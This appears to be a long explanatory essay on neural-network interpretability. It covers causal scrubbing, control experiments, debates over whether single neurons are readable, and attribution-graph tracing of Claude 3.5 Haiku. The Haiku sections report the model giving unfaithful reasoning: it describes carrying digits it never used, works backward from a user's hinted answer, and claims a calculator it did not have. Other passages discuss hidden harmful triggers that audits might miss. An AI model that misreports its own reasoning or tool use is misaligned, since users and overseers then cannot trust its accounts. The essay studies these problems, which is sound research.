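The stricter standard that Gao and colleagues had in mind is causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which activations someone could swap without changing the model's behaviour, and tests it by making those swaps and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, present the method as a way to measure how well an interpretation explains what a model does.

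Suppose a researcher claims that one node in a circuit represents the gender of the name in a sentence, and that the nodes outside the circuit don't matter. To test this, the researcher copies the node's activation from a sentence about Samuel into a sentence about Leo. If the node represents only gender, the model should still predict "he". The researcher also replaces the activation of every node outside the circuit with its activation on other, randomly chosen text.

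A wrong circuit is less likely to pass causal scrubbing than mean ablation. Mean ablation always uses the same number for a given average, so a search can find a circuit that works only with that number, whereas the randomly chosen activations in causal scrubbing keep changing. The swaps inside the circuit also test the meaning the researcher has given each node, which mean ablation doesn't test. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits passed the test of meaning on only some tasks, and that in early experiments random replacement alone was much harder to pass than mean ablation. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is on the right track but may be too strict.

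Another approach is to leave some of the removed nodes switched on. In the example with four nodes, the search kept +3 and +1 and removed two nodes worth −2 each. If a researcher switches each of these back on with a probability of one half, the name's effect is 4, 2 or 0, with an average of 2. An adversary that chooses the most damaging combination switches both back on, and the effect disappears. If the two nodes had been irrelevant, no combination would have changed the effect. The adversarial test is stricter than the random one because the circuit must work with the worst combination the adversary can find, not just with most combinations. The adversary can also switch on nodes that restore the stream to its usual size, so there is less need to fix the scale.

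*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses an adversary of this kind to split a small language model's weights into simpler components. An earlier version of the method used only random ablation. The paper reports that the adversary seemed important for identifying which components really affected an output, and says that this casts doubt on subnetworks found in other ways.

An adversary can also be unfair if it can choose a different combination for every input, because it can then add up many tiny, accidental effects until even a faithful circuit fails. The compact proofs for the number-comparing networks had a similar weakness, since they had to assume that all the errors reinforced one another. The commenter who suspected cancellation therefore makes the adversary choose one combination for a whole batch of inputs.

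### Single weights

In their July 2026 study of single weights, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time instead of pruning, so no search could combine removals that happened to help. Their two models of simple stories came from Drori, and the results are evidence about sparse training itself, which Drori's tests had left open.

For each weight, they kept the best of up to 100 rules that a language model had written. With so many attempts, a rule could easily fit accidents of the text it came from, so they tested it on one new sample of text and then on ten more. The share of weights with a successful rule fell at each step:

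| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The extra samples lowered all the rates, but the rate for Drori's sparse model went from about twice the dense model's to more than six times it.

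Random rules can't explain the successes. A rule that picks 40 percent of all tokens at random would recover about 40 percent of a weight's effect. No rule could apply to more than half of the tokens, so a random one would recover at most about half of the effect, well short of the required 75 percent.

The rules also include details that a label for a whole neuron would miss. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. A weight in the quotation circuit matters inside an open string. No rule based only on the current token could describe it, but a rule that could use tokens up to eight back did well.

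Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the percentages by up to about 30 points, although the four models stayed in the same order. The new text also came from the same kind of source as the old, so the study doesn't show whether the rules hold for unusual inputs.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. When they analyzed the scans with a standard method, places in the salmon's brain seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had made so many comparisons that some looked significant by chance. If a thousand unrelated measurements each have a 5 percent chance of looking significant, about fifty will.

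*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems. The researchers set all the weights of BERT, a language model, at random and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its internal values were correlated with whether the review was positive, and a linear probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, probably because random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them. But it shows only that the information is present. The network can't be using it to judge films, because it hasn't learned anything.

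Sparse autoencoders can produce the same illusion. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature and then used the description to judge which tokens activated it. In many cases, especially with the larger models, the scores for these judgments were similar for random and trained models.

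Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find something real. Even a random network passes on much of the structure of its input, so a feature for one particular word can get a good description. They could tell trained models from random ones by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In random models, most features still responded to only one token or a few.

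Comparison with a random network is a weak test, as the dead salmon paper acknowledges. A trained network may contain several mechanisms that could each produce the same output, as with the backup neuron in the Colosseum example, so different methods can find different explanations that all pass the same tests. The paper proposes trying more varied interventions until the explanations predict different results.

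Simplifying a network can mislead people too. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two directions in which its activations varied most preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. The researchers had to keep at least four directions to recover any of the hard feature. A plot of the top two directions would have suggested that the network had never learned it.

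*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of problem in transformers trained on nested brackets and on code. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar inputs but less well on new kinds. A simplified version sometimes failed where the original succeeded and sometimes did better, in which case someone who trusted the simplification would overestimate the original.

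A simplification can also get the outputs right but the steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied transcoders, which replace a model's MLP layers with more readable features. In an artificial network whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoders could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps.

### What a control experiment needs

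A control has to repeat the entire method, including any search, on something for which the explanation should fail. For a claim about what a network has learned, this means a copy that has random weights but otherwise resembles the original. Heap and colleagues gave each random weight matrix the same average and spread as the trained one. They also fed random noise to a trained model in place of its usual word representations, and the descriptions did little better than chance only in this control. If they had run only this control, the sparse autoencoders would have seemed to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomizing a single block of layers or using a partly trained network, which can help show where or when a network learned something.

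Researchers should also test the circuit search on a false task, like Drori's "when" and "is". Zhang trained circuits to label pictures of one class as an unrelated class, and they were right on 92.9 percent of new images while using 19 percent of the dense model's nodes. With random labels, accuracy was 52.5 percent, close to guessing. The search can therefore build almost any consistent rule out of a trained network, even one that the network doesn't follow. To discourage this, Zhang trained the later circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels.

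The researcher should also compare the circuit with random ones of the same size, repeat the search from different starting points, and test the results on inputs where rival explanations disagree. Drori used same-gender sentences for that last test, to distinguish between two rules. Details of the search can matter a great deal. In one of Zhang's comparisons, a sparse model's circuits were larger than the dense model's by 6.1 percent of all nodes when the training images were sorted by class, but by only 1.5 percent when they were in random order.

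Finally, a circuit should pass a test that was not used to find it. Zhang removed 70 percent of a dense image classifier's weights, which damaged its performance, and then put some of them back. Restoring weights inside a class's own circuit undid 94 percent of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number of similar weights outside the circuit undid only 8 percent. The search for circuits had not used the damaged model, so this is good evidence that the circuits contained much of what each class depended on.

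## Reading the neurons of ordinary networks directly

Researchers train sparse models because the neurons of ordinary networks seem too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata helped create that impression as a co-author of *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper on InceptionV1, but now thinks it was mostly mistaken. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons in ordinary image and language models already have one describable job. If so, people can study them directly, without first training a sparse model or a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the argument a working hypothesis.

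Earlier results had strongly suggested that most individual neurons can't be interpreted. Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which one language model described the neurons of another, and by its most generous measure only about 1.7 percent were interpretable. In a small model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

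Superposition seemed to explain this, and it also discouraged people from studying individual neurons. A network that packs unrelated features together could have packed them in many other ways, so the particular mixture in a neuron would mean almost nothing.

### The cat and car neuron again

Cammarata now thinks that InceptionV1's famous cat and car neuron detects a V shape, which he and his co-authors had missed. According to the journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, they missed it partly because of how researchers generated images to excite a neuron. InceptionV1 learned from so many photographs of cats and dogs that these images contain whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron depends on them.

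Cammarata's team generated images whose effects inside the network were closer to those of real photographs, and also looked for images that suppress the neuron. Fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat excited it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppressed it. The V-shape label had to fit the cat and the car, but a broad enough label can fit almost any two things, so the fireboat is better evidence for it.

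The second example is the car feature that seemed to be spread over several dog neurons, which was the original evidence for superposition. When Cammarata's team retraced the circuit and removed parts of it, they found that the dog neurons detect symmetrical things that face the camera, such as a dog's face or the front of a car.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a feature in superposition is useful only as far as its value can be read back despite interference from other features. So if the network were storing the car in superposition, something later in the network should combine these neurons to recover it. Cammarata reports that nothing does, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

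### InceptionV1 with a better architecture

Nearly the whole last layer looked incoherent, which two misread circuits wouldn't explain. Cammarata blames the architecture. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and its later layers "overflow", a problem that weak tools made look even worse. Cammarata's team retrained it at the same size and on the same training data, adding ordinary improvements that designers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. After that, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

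Cammarata's summary credits these improvements as a group. The best-known improvement of this kind is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, as in a transformer. The original InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so each layer has to reproduce whatever later layers will need. If a layer with 100 neurons receives 70 useful features, it might use 70 neurons to pass them on and have 30 left for new ones. A residual connection carries the old features forward, so the layer can use its neurons to compute new features. 高 reports that over 99 percent of last-layer neurons are also readable in ConvNeXt, a modern image network with residual connections.

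Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The small ones have coarser concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for particular cars. The team also cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. One neuron covered curves and rings, merging about ten earlier detectors for different angles, and two others covered round shapes, whereas superposition would seem to predict ten jumbled neurons.

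This test isn't quite decisive, because curves are fairly common in photographs. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, crowding led to superposition only when features were rare, and networks short of space dropped or merged the common ones. Squeezing a layer that detects many rare objects would be a stronger test of the hypothesis.

If the result holds up, these architectural changes offer a way to build a small readable network with much less compute than weight sparsity, which makes a model need far more compute to train and run. Designers already make the changes because they help networks learn. Cammarata calls the retrained InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands. His feeling isn't yet enough reason to trust the network, and an image classifier has a far narrower job than a language model. But the retrained network is a large improvement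 on one whose last layer its own investigators couldn't understand.

### An audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. Their neurons are slightly more complicated than the ReLU kind. In most current models, including the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, a neuron computes:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Both g (the gate) and u are weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream. If g is 3, SiLU(g) is 2.86, so a u of 2 gives an activation of 5.7 and a u of −2 gives −5.7. If g is −3, SiLU(g) is only −0.14, so the activation is small for either value of u. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and counts their jobs separately.

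In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4 percent. The 90 percent is not directly comparable with the 1.7 percent from 2023 because the model, tools and criterion have changed.

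The estimate also depends on how many of a neuron's activating passages someone reads. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to old technology such as steam engines. Suppose it is active on 1,000 passages, of which the strongest 50 are about the *Titanic*, the next 150 about other voyages and the rest about old technology. Someone who reads only the top 5 percent finds one job, while someone who reads everything finds three. The answer can also change if the cut-off is a fraction of the largest activation instead of a fraction of the passages, or if the same idiom in two languages counts as one job instead of two.

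Cammarata replies that the things a neuron responds to weakly are mostly related to what it responds to strongly. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Some neurons appeared to have extra jobs only because of errors by the auditing tool. It looked only at earlier text, so it missed that the *Titanic* neuron often becomes active when the next word is "boat". In the sets that Cammarata has examined more closely, about 97 percent of poles had no arbitrary mixtures at strong activations, but the sets were small. He would have preferred not to give a single score, but kept one because early reviewers felt unanchored without it.

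He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect new patterns related to ones it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Each step makes sense in hindsight, but the last would be much harder to predict from "iy" alone. A coherent history is therefore more useful for explaining a neuron than for predicting what else will activate it.

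### Tests of the descriptions

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more formal tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each layer's neurons into groups called experts. A component called the router picks a few experts for each token.

They first tested how much the weak activations matter. In each layer they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9 percent. The test removes all the weak activations together, so it also captures effects that are tiny individually but add up. The result is good evidence against the worry that the readable part of a neuron's range is the unimportant part.

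However, the loss is an average. If it starts at 2.0, a 2.9 percent rise is 0.058. That could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or no change on 99 percent of tokens and a rise of 5.8 on the other 1 percent, where the probability of the right token would fall by a factor of about 330. The difference matters a great deal to someone looking for a rare hidden behaviour, though it may not matter much for everyday text.

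Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by circuit, meaning the earlier parts of the network that drove the neuron and the later parts that used its output. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. Grouping by circuit is better than grouping by whether the texts look alike, because texts that look unrelated can involve the same computation. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

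AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95 percent accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, because a description as broad as "ships" would score well even if the neuron responded only to the *Titanic*.

A predictor with high accuracy can still be poor at finding rare events. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the predictor is right 95 percent of the time both when the neuron is active and when it isn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the predictor would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995.

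The simulation test is harder to pass. It replaces the neuron's strong activations, token by token, with values guessed from the description. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and a perfect simulation could undo 0.008 of that, the reported average of 73 percent would mean that the guessed values undid about 0.0058. Heap and colleagues had found that descriptions can score well even in networks with random weights. The simulation test is much less open to that problem because it measures the effect on the model's predictions.

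The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Of all these results, this is the most direct evidence of how well the descriptions apply to new inputs, because the agents had to use them to write text that wasn't in the collection.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, by contrast, found reliable rules for very few individual weights in dense models. The two findings rest on different models and standards, but they would be compatible even without those differences. A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of inputs, so its overall function can be clear even when few of its individual weights have a clear function.

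### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions of neurons concern what makes them active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), Jasmine Shone, in Anthropic's Fellows Program, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic studied neurons' outputs instead. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and they translated these lists into words with a tool called the J-lens.

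One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron would be called polysemantic, because the two topics are unrelated. An existing automatic description of its inputs didn't mention John.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread out, so they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

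This answers an old objection to studying neurons, but inputs still matter. Someone who knows that a neuron promotes "John" can explain an output that contains the name. To predict when the neuron will promote it, they need to know every context in which it does so, including the Gospel, the password cracker and any that nobody has found yet.

### Larger models need more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

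In all four families of dense models, the share fell as the models grew. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5 percent. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as large.

| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
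| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Reading the 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token would take about 79 hours at one per second. The comparison slightly disadvantages large models because their loss is lower to begin with, so 2.9 percent of it is a smaller amount, but this seems unlikely to account for a twentyfold rise.

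inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent of neurons kept leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that is active on every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting it raises the share to about 18 percent. If all the active neurons compete in one ranking, the model needs 12 percent to stay within the same limit.

Another doubt is whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models look selective because of how the router sorts tokens. In two such models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai hasn't run this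 comparison on it.

This is all consistent with the claim that single neurons are readable, but it weakens the suggestion in the word "clean" that the difficult part is over. Cammarata's argument is about why things share a neuron, and it could be right even in a model that needs 286,000 neurons at a time. The 90 percent figure still needs an independent test, which inneratom-ai plans to run.

### How much of superposition is left

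Some of the argument comes from treating superposition and polysemantic neurons as the same thing. Take two features, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons that can be positive or negative:

n₁ = x₁ + x₂

n₂ = x₁ − x₂

Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there are only as many features as neurons, and half the sum of n₁ and n₂ gives x₁ exactly, with no interference. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. The success of sparse autoencoders doesn't prove superposition either, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, they can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

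Evidence from image networks is mixed. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated sets of generated images for 100 random neurons and 100 random autoencoder features on a scale from 1 to 4. The neurons averaged 2.24, and the features scored substantially higher. The researchers call this a small pilot, and it covers only what the generated images show. According to 高, Cammarata's team found nearly the opposite, with autoencoder features responding to a range of inputs several times broader than the original neurons did.

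*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet with principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Explanations based on the components were more complete and easier to understand. However, AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reasonably blame its architecture for this result too.

Perhaps the most useful proposal is to ask where superposition would occur. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream has much more to compress. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which all write to a stream of 5,120 numbers, so at most 5,120 of their output directions can be at right angles to one another. Unless the neurons keep repeating the same few thousand outputs,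 different outputs have to overlap.

Linsefors argues that if the neurons overlapped as well, the interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. Linsefors also notes that the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which splits a model's weights into simpler parts, found fewer working parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata can be mostly correct about neurons even though superposition makes the stream between them hard to read.

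### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

Other researchers object that the essay promises too much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things, because ARC's standard for understanding, as its work on *AlgZoo* showed, requires much more than a description of every neuron.

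Cammarata answers that readable neurons are the starting point. With reliable parts to study, people can watch how data flows between them and use large numbers of AI agents to test explanations. This seems like a reasonable research plan, and neurons already have some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), for instance, they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

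How well neuron descriptions predict a model's behaviour depends a lot on the text that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Models tend to surprise people in these conditions. The post also proposes judging an explanation by whether it tells us more about what the model will do than we could guess by reading the prompt.

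Ruling out hidden behaviour is further off. If 2 to 4 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have no explanation, that leaves 65,000 to 130,000, and a trigger for harmful behaviour might need only a few. The trigger could also be in a rare, weak offshoot of a neuron that already has a sensible description, or in the attention heads, which the audit of neurons doesn't cover.

The best evidence that ordinary neurons can explain a particular behaviour predates the essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control how a model handled a grammar task, but the full circuits were still too large for a person to read.

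## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answers

A description of every neuron still doesn't explain how a model got from a particular question to a particular answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to trace this for one answer at a time, using diagrams called attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial product that Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight model. Anthropic retired the model on 19 February 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations*, which lists two newer Haiku models.

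### How the graphs work

The researchers considered Haiku's neurons too tangled to trace, so they replaced its MLP layers with a transcoder, a second network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using features that are mostly inactive. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder imitates the calculation between two points in the model, so its features can serve as the steps of a circuit. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already used transcoders to find circuits.

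Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. For the third layer, for example:

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream at that layer, a₃ is the list of feature activations and ŷ₃ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalizes both wrong predictions and active features. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token.

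Its predictions were off by 21.7 percent on a normalized measure. To make up the difference, the researchers add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the real MLP output minus the predicted one. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning that each head mixes the tokens in the same proportions as it did in the original run, and they freeze the scale used in normalization. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple multiplication:

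contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 1 = 3 from a feature for naming capitals, and 1 from error terms. Features then account for 5 of the total input of 6. The researchers do the same for the "Texas" feature, which gets much of its input from "Dallas", and so on back to the prompt. The real graph contained this two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

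Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes those with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth as many features and other nodes, but they explain about 20 percent less of the model's behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

### What the error terms hide

An error term is whatever the transcoder failed to capture, so nobody can interpret it. It affects later features but has no inputs of its own, so the trace stops there. Some of what the transcoder misses is probably concepts too rare to have their own feature, even among 30 million.

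Tracing works worst on unusual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This matters for safety because people who want to misuse a model often write strange prompts. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, and say that finding nothing wrong would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

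### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps, it works out the rough size of the sum and its last digit separately. For 36 + 59, the main features are:

| Path | From the two numbers | Combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | about 36, about 60 | "near 36 plus near 60" | sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | ends in 6, ends in 9 | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | sum ends in 5 |

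Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if "near 92" means 88 to 97, the answer has to be 95. The full graph also has a medium-precision path, and the features for exact answers appear only near the end.

The combination features work like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this extra step. Before its threshold, a feature just adds up its inputs, so if f(a, b) is its total input for a + b, then

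f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose the feature is meant to detect sums of 5 and becomes active above zero. Both terms on the left must then be positive, so at least one on the right is too, which means the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature therefore can't reliably detect a sum in one step from the separate numbers.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a final 6, which weakened the whole last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the same last digit as 9 plus 9. Reversing the features for a final 9 should then have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment therefore supports the existence of two separate paths but not a precise theory of how they combine.

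Haiku also uses the addition features on text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Haiku predicted the year in a citation of that volume, the feature for 6 plus 9 helped it reach 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Addition is unusually easy to study because the researchers could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that relying on samples of ordinary text had led them to mislabel some features. For example, they had thought a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" meant "the sum ends in 5". They expect such mistakes to be much more common for features about refusal or harm, where no complete set of examples exists.

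### What Haiku wrote about its method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", then added the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same two paths as before and no carrying. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that nobody had described in words.

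The written explanation is still a good way to check that 95 is correct, but it is a poor guide to how Haiku will do on other sums. Someone who believed it would expect mistakes mainly when there is a one to carry, whereas Haiku could get the rough size wrong in any sum. This is a single small example, but the question was easy, the answer was correct and fluent, and there was no obvious reason for the explanation to be wrong. A user couldn't have discovered the mismatch by reading more carefully.

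### Working backwards from a hint

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can be misleading too. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. In the prompt, the user also mentioned working the problem out by hand and getting 4.

Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to get 4. The graph shows that it had worked backward to the 0.8 from the user's suggested answer of 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so a reader could easily have taken the 0.8 for honest rounding.

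Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made Haiku less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, Haiku correctly found that the square root of 64 is 8, whatever the user suggested. The graph showed that it actually used this step.

So a model's written reasoning is sometimes an accurate record of how it reached an answer and sometimes a justification for an answer it had already chosen. The experiment with different hints requires no access to the model's internals. Someone who suspects that a model is following a suggestion can change the suggestion and see whether the reasoning changes with it. The graph also shows how the 0.8 arose, but not why Haiku relied on the hint.

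Without a hint, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, though Lindsey and colleagues add that their method may have missed one. They also had a good idea of what they would find in all these examples, so an investigator who didn't know where to look would have a harder time.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

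Haiku also has a mechanism that helps prevent hallucinations, or invented answers. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it had no record of him. The graph traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which get much of their input from features that are active in any conversation with a user. Declining to answer is therefore the default, and features for unfamiliar names reinforce it.

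When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a sport more or less at random, such as chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Several of the known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan.

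A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the "can't answer" features start at 10 and Haiku declines whenever they stay above 5:

| Name | Suppression by familiarity | What remains | Can Haiku name a correct answer? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 12 | 0 | yes | correct answer |
| Michael Batkin | 0 | 10 | no | declines |
| Andrej Karpathy | 6 | 4 | no | invented answer |

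The mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, which only roughly predicts whether Haiku can answer a particular question about that person. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-answer features in the Karpathy question, Haiku eventually declined to answer.

This explanation gives users a reason to be suspicious of Haiku's claims about obscure facts in well-known people's lives, even when it sounds confident. But it's based on only a few names, and Lindsey and colleagues didn't measure how many of Haiku's hallucinations start this way. In one test, activating the unfamiliar-name features also wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, so their description of the circuit must be incomplete.

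### How much the experiments confirm

The graphs describe the substitute model, so the researchers checked the main steps by changing activations in Haiku itself. For the Dallas question, suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming capitals almost unchanged, as expected from the graph. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

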